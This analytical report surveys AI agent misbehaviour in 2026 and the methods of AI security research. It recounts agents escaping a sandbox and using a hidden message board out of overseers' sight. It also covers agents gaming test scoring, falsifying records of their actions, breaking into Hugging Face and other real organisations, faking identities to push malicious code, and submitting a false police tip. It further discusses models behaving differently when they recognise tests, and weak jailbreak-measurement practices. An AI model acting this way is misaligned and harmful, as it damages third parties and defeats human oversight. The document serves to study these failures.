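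Lee and colleagues used a similar control, in which reminders contained only an automated notice and no instruction to continue. These reminders did not significantly change the violation rate in 23 of 24 comparisons, so the extra violations apparently came from the instruction. Such an instruction puts pressure on the agent, but it is realistic, since developers commonly tell agents to continue until the work is done.

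Another dispute concerns words such as "scheming" and "deception", which suggest human motives. AISI uses "cheating" without implying that a model meant to deceive anyone. Li and colleagues are less careful, applying the label "proactive deception" whenever a model broke a rule under the softer wording of a job but not under the stricter one. Each version was run only once, so the pattern could easily be due to chance, and it is not evidence about motive.

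A model's written reasoning is better evidence, but it may not reflect what produced the action. Anthropic has also examined internal activity in Claude Mythos 5 and concludes that the model is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it takes them. Even this does not establish that the model has motives like a person's. Many purposes do not require settling that question. Lee and colleagues counted a violation when a protected record changed, regardless of what the model wrote about it, and a company whose payment went out without a signature has the same problem whatever the model's motive. Motive matters more when developers choose a remedy, because clearer instructions may help a model that misunderstood a rule but not one that understood the rule and broke it anyway.

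### When a model recognises a test

A model may notice that its surroundings are artificial and change its behaviour. Suppose it recognises the test in a share a of runs, misbehaves at rate r₁ in those runs, and at rate r₀ in the rest. The test then measures

a·r₁ + (1 − a)·r₀

If the model never suspects a test in real use, and the scenario is otherwise realistic, the true rate is r₀. The error is therefore a(r₁ − r₀), which can be positive or negative. For example, a model might have a true rate of 10 per cent and recognise 80 per cent of its tests. If it never misbehaves when it suspects a test, the measured rate is 2 per cent. If it treats suspected tests as games with no real victims and misbehaves in half of them, the measured rate is 42 per cent.

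Lynch and colleagues cite evidence for the first kind of error. When researchers suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from zero to about 7 per cent. The suppression may have had other effects, so 7 per cent is not necessarily the true rate, but the original rate of zero now looks less reassuring.

The evidence for the second kind is weaker. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the laboratory experiment more often than any other model, and it also mentioned most often that it might be in a test, in 12 of 20 runs. It secretly sabotaged the experiment in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight, a difference that could easily be chance. It may also have recognised the test in some of the other eight without mentioning it.

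Counting how often a model mentions being tested does not show how often it recognises a test. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models. Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned it far less than GPT-5.5, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. GPT-5.6 Sol may be worse at recognising tests, or it may recognise them without writing about it.

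METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, because OpenAI's monitoring had evidently caught many cases and more serious tendencies would probably have shown up too. If future models show far fewer faults, METR might become more worried, because training could have taught them to avoid detection. Outside testers cannot rule this out by examining a finished model before release, and METR says they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

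## Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Over the next three months, Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenAI itself reported more cases in which agents had acted against real organisations. No attacker had directed these agents, so the cases count as misbehaviour, like the cheating in controlled tests, but they affected people who had nothing to do with the tests.

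### Ten weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI trains and tests agents in sandboxes, many of which have no internet access. The agents still need software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package store on its own network. The agents shared one set of login details, and Artifactory could reach the internet to download packages.

According to a technical report that OpenAI published in August, the trouble began during training, on fairly ordinary tasks. On 8 May an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using Google Drive files that it could not open. It tried to make Artifactory, a package store, fetch them, but failed and left a stray file behind. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing protein database, left a note in Artifactory asking others to upload the file if they had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message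 board. By 26 May agents had used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, and a month later some of them gained administrator access to Artifactory.

OpenAI's staff saw signs of this several times before they understood it.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not learn what this meant |
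| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network | Staff traced this to a hacking test and the message board, but advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Artifactory had failed under the agents' activity, and staff found an administrator-level break-in | Staff rebuilt Artifactory, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual use of Artifactory credentials | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

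The rebuild happened to erase the message board and closed the route to administrator access. But the people in charge did not know that agents had been working together, so they treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software. Early on 8 July agents found another way onto the internet, and later that day they started a new message board.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The best account of the next few days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, studied about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

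The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use that weakness to obtain a hidden string, or "flag". On 8 July an agent whose task was impossible found that it could post messages as folder names, and used this to ask for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had used this message board.

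Within hours the agents had also worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could have submitted the correct answer to every task and received full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that the scoring software would check whether they had used the intended weakness. They spent the following days trying to deceive this check, which OpenAI's version did not have.

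The agents organised this work in some detail. One agent with a large computing budget handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Agents could place a "hold" on a piece of work or veto it, though one agent allowed only about 40 seconds for objections before going ahead. Some agents persuaded others that had nearly used up their budgets to give up their chance of passing, for instance by submitting early so that a hidden script could report how the scoring worked.

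On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' login credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next morning the same agent uploaded a dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal private data, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. Roughly 700 agents joined the attack, including more than 90 per cent of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board. OpenAI found that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from access to one server to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure.

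Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, for reasons METR could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. It discovered that its agents were behind the attack on 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had stopped it and after agents had also taken administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI (2026) disclosed this publicly on 21 July.

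### Why the agents kept going

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives four causes: reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another.

The reward hacking had started in training. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. The agent used a flaw in the test environment to copy the original and received a high reward, which reinforced the behaviour. After the incident, OpenAI searched its training records and found that agents had probed their surroundings in forbidden ways increasingly often as training went on. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that had been through this training. The others ran on OpenAI's publicly sold model GPT-5.6 Sol with its cybersecurity filters turned off.

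OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent, and ExploitGym gave it many reasons to persist. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from these 198. The other 700 tasks supplied only 7 per cent, so the ratio between the two rates of discussion is

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Tasks that no model had solved were about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as tasks that at least one model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Many of the unsolved tasks probably had no honest solution. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be exploited through the intended weakness. The share that OpenAI's models never solved was lower, at 22 per cent, perhaps because OpenAI's scoring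 accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it.

Unauthorised communication seems to have grown out of OpenAI's training of agents to divide up work through an official collaboration tool. In rare cases during training, agents had improvised other channels when the tool was switched off. The total amount of unauthorised communication stayed fairly steady, but serious cases, such as passing data to agents on other tasks, rose sharply.

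In the clearest example of an adopted goal, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation. This resembles prompt injection, since the agent obeyed text from a source with no authority over it. But no attacker wrote the text, so a defence that looks for hostile outsiders could have missed it. A few agents did refuse, including one that saw others running code on Hugging Face's servers and called this "clearly unethical".

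OpenAI's technical report describes the agents that attacked Hugging Face as looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that they were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked, since they already had the flags. If METR is right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

Agents also tampered with the record of their own actions. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent, an agent made it look as if it had run one command when it had run another. All the examples METR found were small and obvious trials, and the agents' reasoning showed that they wanted to fool the scoring software. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes in a summary that agents only rarely seemed to want to deceive people. In one of the worst cases, an agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a misleading description.

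METR's investigation has substantial limits, most of which METR points out. The team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates. OpenAI could also redact the report, but METR says it noted in the report any removal that was important to its conclusions. The team agreed its seven questions with OpenAI, which had asked for one of them. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free computing. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so copies of GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it gave a misleading picture. METR did not investigate how training produced the behaviour, so the evidence for that part of the explanation comes only from OpenAI.

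### Claude models that mistook real companies for targets

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest break-in was in April. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins.

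All six runs used a test environment from the security company Irregular. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open, so Claude did not have to break out of the environment. It used basic methods, such as guessing weak passwords. The three models involved behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real.

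Claude Opus 4.7 was attacking a fictional company that shared its name with a real website. In four runs it attacked the real company instead and reached a database with several hundred rows of customer or business data. It eventually identified the system as real in all four runs but continued the attack.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, so it first looked for a phone number to register one, and even tried to find money to pay for the number. The package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials Claude then used to gain further access. Early on, Claude had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then wrongly concluded that it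 was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026.

An internal research model scanned about 9,000 addresses and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unconnected to the test.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it has the chance. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many runs had both an open connection and a task that led Claude to look for one. The three cases also involved different tasks, so they are weak evidence that newer models behave better.

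In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning how well the models' behaviour matches what people want. By September it was more critical of the models. A search of 481 million transcripts had brought the number of incidents to four, all in tests from the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic's fuller assessment identified two alignment problems, recklessness in pursuit of a task and "biased reasoning", in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The revised view seems right because, although the false instruction explains why Claude began these attacks, Opus 4.7 carried on after it had worked out the truth.

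### Fake identities in a British test

Agents deceived members of the public during a test run by AISI itself. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI found 19 actions outside the limits of the test, spread across 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run.

In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent under test tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone questioned the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. It also sent files to real people and attempted prompt injection by planting instructions where it expected other AI tools to read them. According to Scientific American's *AI agents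 went rogue again*, AISI called this its clearest example of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. A member of the public opened one of the agent's files, but suspected it was malicious and used an isolated environment. The agents' activity began on 25 July. AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July, when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

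AISI had given the agents open internet access and asked for the developers' cybersecurity filters to be turned off, to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents therefore did not escape from a sandbox. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, since AISI had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where the instructions were correct. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood they were dealing with real people.

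Mythos 5 acted outside the limits more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, in nine of 43 runs (21 per cent) compared with one of 35 (3 per cent). But the runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained effort. Much of the gap between the models could therefore be due to one unusual run and its effect on the others.

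### Government websites and everyday use

In September OpenAI apologised because one of its agents had hacked an Australian health data portal. Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes this as the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website.

Anthropic disclosed more cases on 9 October, many of them on US federal, state and local agency websites. In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip, claiming to remember someone near the scene who matched the description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia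 crime website* (2026), the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days later.

Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to fill in forms. A careful person would still have known not to submit a false murder tip. The case required no hacking ability, and Haiku is the smallest of Anthropic's current model types, so limiting tests of the most capable models would not have prevented it. In other cases, Claude obtained public data for free that agencies normally sell, or used link-shortening services to get round restrictions. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping.

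Google's and Meta's agents have also misbehaved. METR's earlier investigation of four developers, including these two, found 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR now wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst cases, with access to the models and their training data.

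Developers can search their own records, but much of what agents do for ordinary customers becomes known only if the customer complains. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched conversations posted on the social network X for such complaints and identified nearly 700 cases in which an AI system appeared to deceive its user or disregard instructions. The collection is useful because it covers products that people use, rather than models with their filters switched off.

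The collected cases cannot show how often agents misbehave, because nobody knows how many conversations they came from or what share of failures people post. If users post one case in 100, there were about 70,000; if they post one in 10,000, about 7 million. People are more likely to share a dramatic failure than a dull one, and they cannot report a deception they did not notice. Some posts may also be jokes or leave out what the user asked for. A rise in cases could just reflect more people using agents.

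### Faulty tests or a warning shot?

Some observers blame the tests more than the models. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, a company blog post about the AISI incident, argues that testers create the conditions for misconduct when they give hacking agents internet access and rely on written instructions to contain them. A good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic told its agents something false about their surroundings, AISI left internet access open, and OpenAI set unsolvable tasks. All three had switched off filters that customers' agents normally have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that a search of recent tests in the company's own sandboxes found no case of a model breaking out to reach outside systems.

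OpenAI's later experiments support this conclusion. When it ran ExploitGym again with the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. However, it had improved that monitoring with this incident in mind, so the monitoring may do less well against new kinds of misbehaviour.

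OpenAI nevertheless calls the incident a "warning shot". One of the outside investigators does too, in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, and adds that it might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. The strongest evidence for this comes from OpenAI. Agents escaped a sandbox that was meant to be closed, using flaws that neither OpenAI nor Artifactory's maker had known about, and when OpenAI repaired one route, they found another within days. Many noted that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and did it anyway. The behaviour had started with a spreadsheet and a protein file, well before anyone gave these agents an impossible hacking task.

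The faults in the tests explain how agents reached real systems. They explain less well what the agents did next, because under similar conditions some agents stopped and others did not. Anthropic's research model stopped its attack when it recognised that its target was a real company, and a few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the others. This suggests that training can make a difference, although nobody has yet shown how reliably.

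"Rogue" is still a misleading word if it suggests that the agents had plans of their own. Anthropic saw no sign of this in its cases, and OpenAI's agents were working towards a passing score on a test. But testers cannot rely on such modest goals to keep agents harmless. They also cannot avoid all the conditions that led to these incidents, because to find out what a model can do, they have to give it very hard tasks and switch off the filters that would block its attempts.

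## Which risks the studies stress and how far their numbers hold

Most published research on the weaknesses of language models is about attacks, especially jailbreaks, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without anyone attacking them. People who write standards from this research need to know which failures it covers thinly and how far they can trust its figures.

### What researchers study

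*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks in 932 papers from 2023 to mid-2026. The team, from the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to read the papers and checked samples by hand. A paper can appear in more than one row below.

| Type of attack | Papers |
|---|---|
| Jailbreaking | 712 |
| Prompt injection | 192 |
| Extracting private information | 55 |
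| Disrupting a service | 49 |
| Interfering with how a model picks its next token | 44 |

The papers came from a single database with no published criteria for inclusion. Iyer and colleagues argue that if the database favours popular subjects, neglected subjects must be even more neglected than the counts suggest. This seems backwards, since a database that favoured jailbreak papers would make other subjects look rarer than they are. The count also leaves out data poisoning, other attacks on training, and misbehaviour, which involves no attacker.

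As the products change, researchers have begun to study different attacks. Between late 2023 and early 2026, the share of distinct attacks in the collection that get round a model's safety training fell from 92 to 74 per cent, while the share that hijack agents and their tools rose from 5 to 16 per cent.

Standard tests cover fewer risks than the papers do. Iyer and colleagues classified attacks in a grid of four aims and six methods, and found that three leading benchmarks covered at most six of its 24 squares. The three are HarmBench, which tests jailbreaks, and InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test prompt injection. They also checked three other benchmarks, and none of the six tests attacks that disrupt a service, although published attacks can make a system use 46 times as many tokens, which the operator pays for. Natanzi and Tang also call availability, meaning whether a system keeps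 working, "particularly under-discussed". Their survey covers eight stages, from data collection to maintenance, but doesn't rank them, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a guide to priorities.

Older research emphasized different risks. Piao, Li and Woods (2025) looked at AI security papers from four leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*. More than half of the papers dealt with data poisoning, copying a model by querying it, or inputs subtly altered to cause errors. Much of that work concerned AI other than language models, such as image classifiers.

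### What the risk lists rank

Many companies start from the ranked lists of software risks published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit. OWASP released its third Top 10 for language model applications in August 2026. According to SC Media, the risks are, in order, prompt injection, disclosure of sensitive information, excessive agency, supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in document search, and improper handling of outputs. Excessive agency, the entry closest to misbehaviour, means giving a system more power than its task needs.

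The order of OWASP's list mostly reflects a vote among practitioners. Prompt injection came first for the third time despite relatively few recorded incidents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. OWASP also analysed a collection of real incidents for this edition, and the security company Invicti (2026) reports that the results did not always match the vote. The ranking is therefore better evidence of what security staff worry about than of what causes most harm.

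In December 2025 OWASP (2025) released a separate list for agents, which it says responds to incidents such as hidden prompts that made office assistants leak data. "Agent goal hijack" comes first. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* also lists insecure communication between agents. That entry looks well chosen, since OpenAI's agents were using a package store as a message board within six months, although they opened that channel themselves.

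The *International AI Safety Report 2026* starts from harm to people instead of weaknesses in software, and it explicitly includes misbehaviour under malfunctions. OWASP's list for models, by contrast, draws attention mainly to attackers.

### What the incident databases record

Two public databases collect reports of harm from all kinds of AI. The AI Incident Database includes any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated. The OECD's monitor counts an event as an incident only if it led to harm, and lists events that could have led to harm separately as "hazards". A near miss can therefore be an incident in the first database and a hazard in the second. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) treats both counts as reasonable lower bounds for most kinds of harm, because many cases go unreported.

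*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that Stanford's AI Index recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It calls these figures severe underestimates, since companies have commercial reasons to keep quiet and the law requires reports only of serious cases. If so, the growth is uncertain too, because more people used AI in 2025 than in 2023 and journalists paid it more attention.

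*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 967 risks from researchers' frameworks with 869 incidents recorded up to January 2025.

| Category | Share of researchers' risks (%) | Share of incidents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 17 | 22 |
| Misinformation | 6 | 13 |
| Leaks of private information | 6 | 7 |
| Security weaknesses and attacks | 6 | 1 |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | 18 | 4 |

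Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 15 per cent of incidents. Cases of an AI pursuing its own goals made up less than 1 per cent, but the data ends well before the break-ins of 2026.

The table is only a rough guide. A language model sorted the incidents, and when Rao and colleagues tested it on risks that people had already sorted, it matched the human sorting 83 per cent of the time. Errors at that rate could easily double or halve the size of a category with 1 per cent of the cases. Many of the incidents also have nothing to do with language models. They include deepfake videos and a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers. A risk that appears in many frameworks has not necessarily received much research.

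Other evidence still supports this. Piao and colleagues linked about 320 incidents up to 2024 to particular AI companies. Of these, 26 per cent involved discrimination or toxic content and 15 per cent involved misinformation. Only 5 per cent of the 264 companies they studied accepted reports of such problems through their programmes for reporting security flaws.

### Why attention and harm diverge

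Jailbreaks are easy to study because a researcher needs only a list of harmful requests, access to a model and a way to score the answers, all available ready-made. It is much harder to find out whether a chatbot gradually misleads the people who rely on it, because that takes volunteers and months of observation.

Incident databases have a different bias, because they depend heavily on the news. The 869 incidents that Rao and colleagues used came from 4,406 media reports. News outlets are more likely to report a faked video of a politician than a slow decline in job quality, which has no date and no obvious culprit. Rao and colleagues therefore defend researchers' interest in social and economic harm as forward-looking, even though such harm makes up a small share of incidents.

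Some failures leave evidence only in company records. The public learned of the break-ins by Claude models only because Anthropic searched its own transcripts. Victims of prompt injection may never notice the attack.

When one risk is detected less often than another, it can look rarer even if it is more common. Suppose that in one year injected instructions cause 1,000 data leaks, of which 1 per cent are detected, and deepfakes cause 100 frauds, of which half are detected. A database of detected cases would contain 10 leaks and 50 frauds, so fraud would look five times as common as leaks when it was really a tenth as common. The small number of recorded injections is therefore only weak evidence that they do little harm, but it is not evidence that they do great harm.

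Research on a risk can also reduce the harm it causes. If developers fix a weakness because researchers found it early, few incidents will follow, and the research will later look excessive. Incident counts are most useful to a standards body for spotting harms that researchers have missed, such as fraud, but a low count is a poor reason to stop addressing a risk that tests have shown to be real.

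### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

Even when researchers study the right failure, their methods may be weak. *Chasing Shadows*, which Evertz, Risse and colleagues presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in February 2026, checked 72 papers from leading security and software conferences in 2023 and 2024 for nine common pitfalls. Two reviewers read each paper separately and then settled their differences. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7 per cent of the pitfalls they contained.

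The five most common are below. The counts include papers that the reviewers thought only partly or probably affected.

| Pitfall | Papers affected | Papers that discussed it |
|---|---|---|
| Not identifying the exact version of the model | 62 | 0 |
| Test data that the model may have seen in training | 47 | 10 |
| Applying results from one model to others without testing them | 34 | 5 |
| Cutting off inputs too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
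| Relying on one fixed or vague prompt | 23 | 5 |

The other four are training on unchecked web data, training on text from other models, trusting labels that a model assigned, and mistaking an irrelevant pattern for real skill.

"Every paper" sounds worse than it is, because a paper can be counted just for leaving out a model's version number, though that omission can matter. Evertz and colleagues gave models a secret and tried 1,000 times to extract it from each version. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed it in 4.6 per cent of attempts, and the next in 16.1 per cent. A paper that named only "GPT-3.5 Turbo" could have reported either figure. For GPT-4o, the three versions ranged from 0.1 to 1 per cent, so the version made little practical difference.

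Open-weight models also vary because people often compress them to run on smaller computers. Two equally compressed copies of CodeLlama 7B from different suppliers revealed the secret in 15 per cent and 58 per cent of attempts.

The finding on leaked test data is less certain. Of the 47 papers, 27 were only "likely" affected, usually because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. But when Evertz and colleagues asked seven models to complete 100 entries from one such dataset, none reproduced any of them, so being online did not mean that a model had memorised the data. Leaks do inflate results where they happen. In a separate experiment, training models on a fifth of the test questions raised their scores by 0.08 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

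Only 38 of the 72 papers studied the security or safety of language models themselves. The rest used models as tools, for example to find flaws in software. The review did not recalculate the papers' results, so it cannot show how many of their conclusions are wrong. The review does give a good reason to check the methods behind a figure before basing a rule on it.

### What a success rate leaves out

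Researchers sometimes compare attack success rates without allowing for the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a study in which a new jailbreak succeeded on 89 per cent of requests and an established one on 31 per cent. The new method generated 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while the established one generated a single answer. With 392 independent tries, even a 1 per cent chance of success per try gives a 98 per cent chance of at least one success.

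They then sent harmful requests without a jailbreak to an old model, Llama 2 7B Chat. They tried each request 50 times with the randomness turned up, and got at least one harmful answer to 83 per cent of the requests. In another team's comparison of 17 jailbreaks, the best one succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to the same model with a similar number of tries. The two teams scored answers differently, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but much of that jailbreak's apparent success may have come from repetition.

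The results depend just as much on the choice of requests. The comparison of 17 jailbreaks used 160 supposedly harmful requests, including one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of its ten requests about political activities. A model that helps with requests that break no policy is behaving properly but gets a worse score.

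A person or a program also has to decide whether each attack worked. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the software that scored the answers.

Scoring software makes mistakes, and it can make different mistakes on different models. Let s be the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. On average, the measured rate is

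t·s + f·(1 − s)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two equally vulnerable models. Attacks succeed 50 per cent of the time on each, and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on each. For the first model, the judge recognises 90 per cent of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30 per cent of failed ones as successes, so the measured success rate is 60 per cent. For the second, those figures are 76 and 16 per cent, so the measured rate is 46 per cent and the model looks clearly safer.

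False alarms matter most for the models that best resist attacks. If 0.2 per cent of attacks succeed, and the judge catches 90 per cent of successes but also counts 1 per cent of failures as successes, the measured rate is about 1.2 per cent. That is six times the true rate, and about 85 per cent of the counted successes are errors. For rates below about 1 per cent, researchers need to read the counted successes themselves.

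Wan and colleagues ran eight judges on the same 1,040 answers from two old Llama models, and the measured attack success rates ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. HarmBench's classifier gave rates of 4.4 per cent for Llama 2 and 1.9 per cent for Llama 3, though that gap could be chance. OpenAI's moderation tool reversed the order, with 3.5 per cent for Llama 2 and 7.7 per cent for Llama 3, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs. A person who read all the answers found almost no difference, at 4.2 and 5.0 per cent. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the answers, but when attacks rarely succeed, a few disputed borderline cases can decide which model looks safer.

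Judges sometimes disagree because they measure different things. In *INFUSE*, a language model counted 19.6 per cent of the attacked runs as compromised, while a check against fixed rules counted 15.4 per cent. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, an attack succeeded only if the model also hid the harmful action, and by that measure Gemini 2.5 Pro was 17 times as vulnerable as Claude Opus 4.5. Opus hid only about a quarter of its harmful actions, a much smaller share than Gemini did, so without the requirement to hide them Gemini would be about eight times as vulnerable as Opus.

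Safeguards can make a larger difference than any of this, as OpenAI found when it reran its hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. A bare model's rate is therefore no substitute for a finished product's, and a buyer can learn very little by comparing one company's bare model with another's finished product.

### Two fair tests that disagree

Two well-run tests can rank the same models differently. In *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) attacked 13 models in AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. They placed the same malicious instruction either in a tool's output or in the description of what the tool does, and kept the tasks and scoring the same.

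| Model | Success through a tool's result (%) | Success through its description (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.8 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9 | 6.8 |

A buyer would choose Gemini based only on the results for tool outputs, but GPT-4.1 based only on those for descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs among the thirteen models, 35 changed order between the two tests. About 39 would be expected to change if the rankings were unrelated, so a model's place in one ranking barely predicts its place in the other.

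Both tests are valid because real attackers can use either route. A company that writes all its own tools controls their descriptions and should worry mostly about tool results, while one that installs tools from strangers needs both tests. For most of the 13 models, testing descriptions as well revealed little extra risk, since the higher of the two rates was typically only 1.4 percentage points above the rate for tool results. Gemini 3 Flash was an exception, which nobody could have known in advance.

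The same problem affects tests of defences. One defence, which repeats the user's request after the outside text, stopped many attacks through tool results but left models much more exposed to attacks through tool descriptions. A filter that checked the descriptions reduced both kinds of attack.

### What 78 runs can show

Small numbers add another kind of uncertainty. In the British government's July tests, agents running on Mythos 5 acted outside the limits in nine of 43 runs, or 21 per cent, and those running on GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, or 3 per cent. A 95 per cent confidence interval gives a range of true rates that fit such a result. Statisticians build it so that, over many repeated tests, about 95 per cent of the intervals contain the true rate. For small samples they often use Wilson's formula, in which p is the observed rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96:

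[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

The interval for the true rate runs from about 11 to 35 per cent for Mythos 5 and from about 0.5 to 15 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The upper end is about three times the lower end for Mythos 5 and almost thirty times for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The models' true rates may still differ even though the intervals overlap slightly. By Fisher's exact test, which compares the two counts directly, a gap at least this unlikely would occur about 2 per cent of the time if the models had the same true rate. On these figures alone, Mythos 5 looks more prone to such behaviour.

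Both calculations assume that the runs are independent. But AISI reported that later agents used messages and accounts that an earlier one had left behind, so once one run had gone wrong, others became more likely to. Nine linked runs contain less information than nine independent ones, so the true uncertainty is larger than either calculation suggests.

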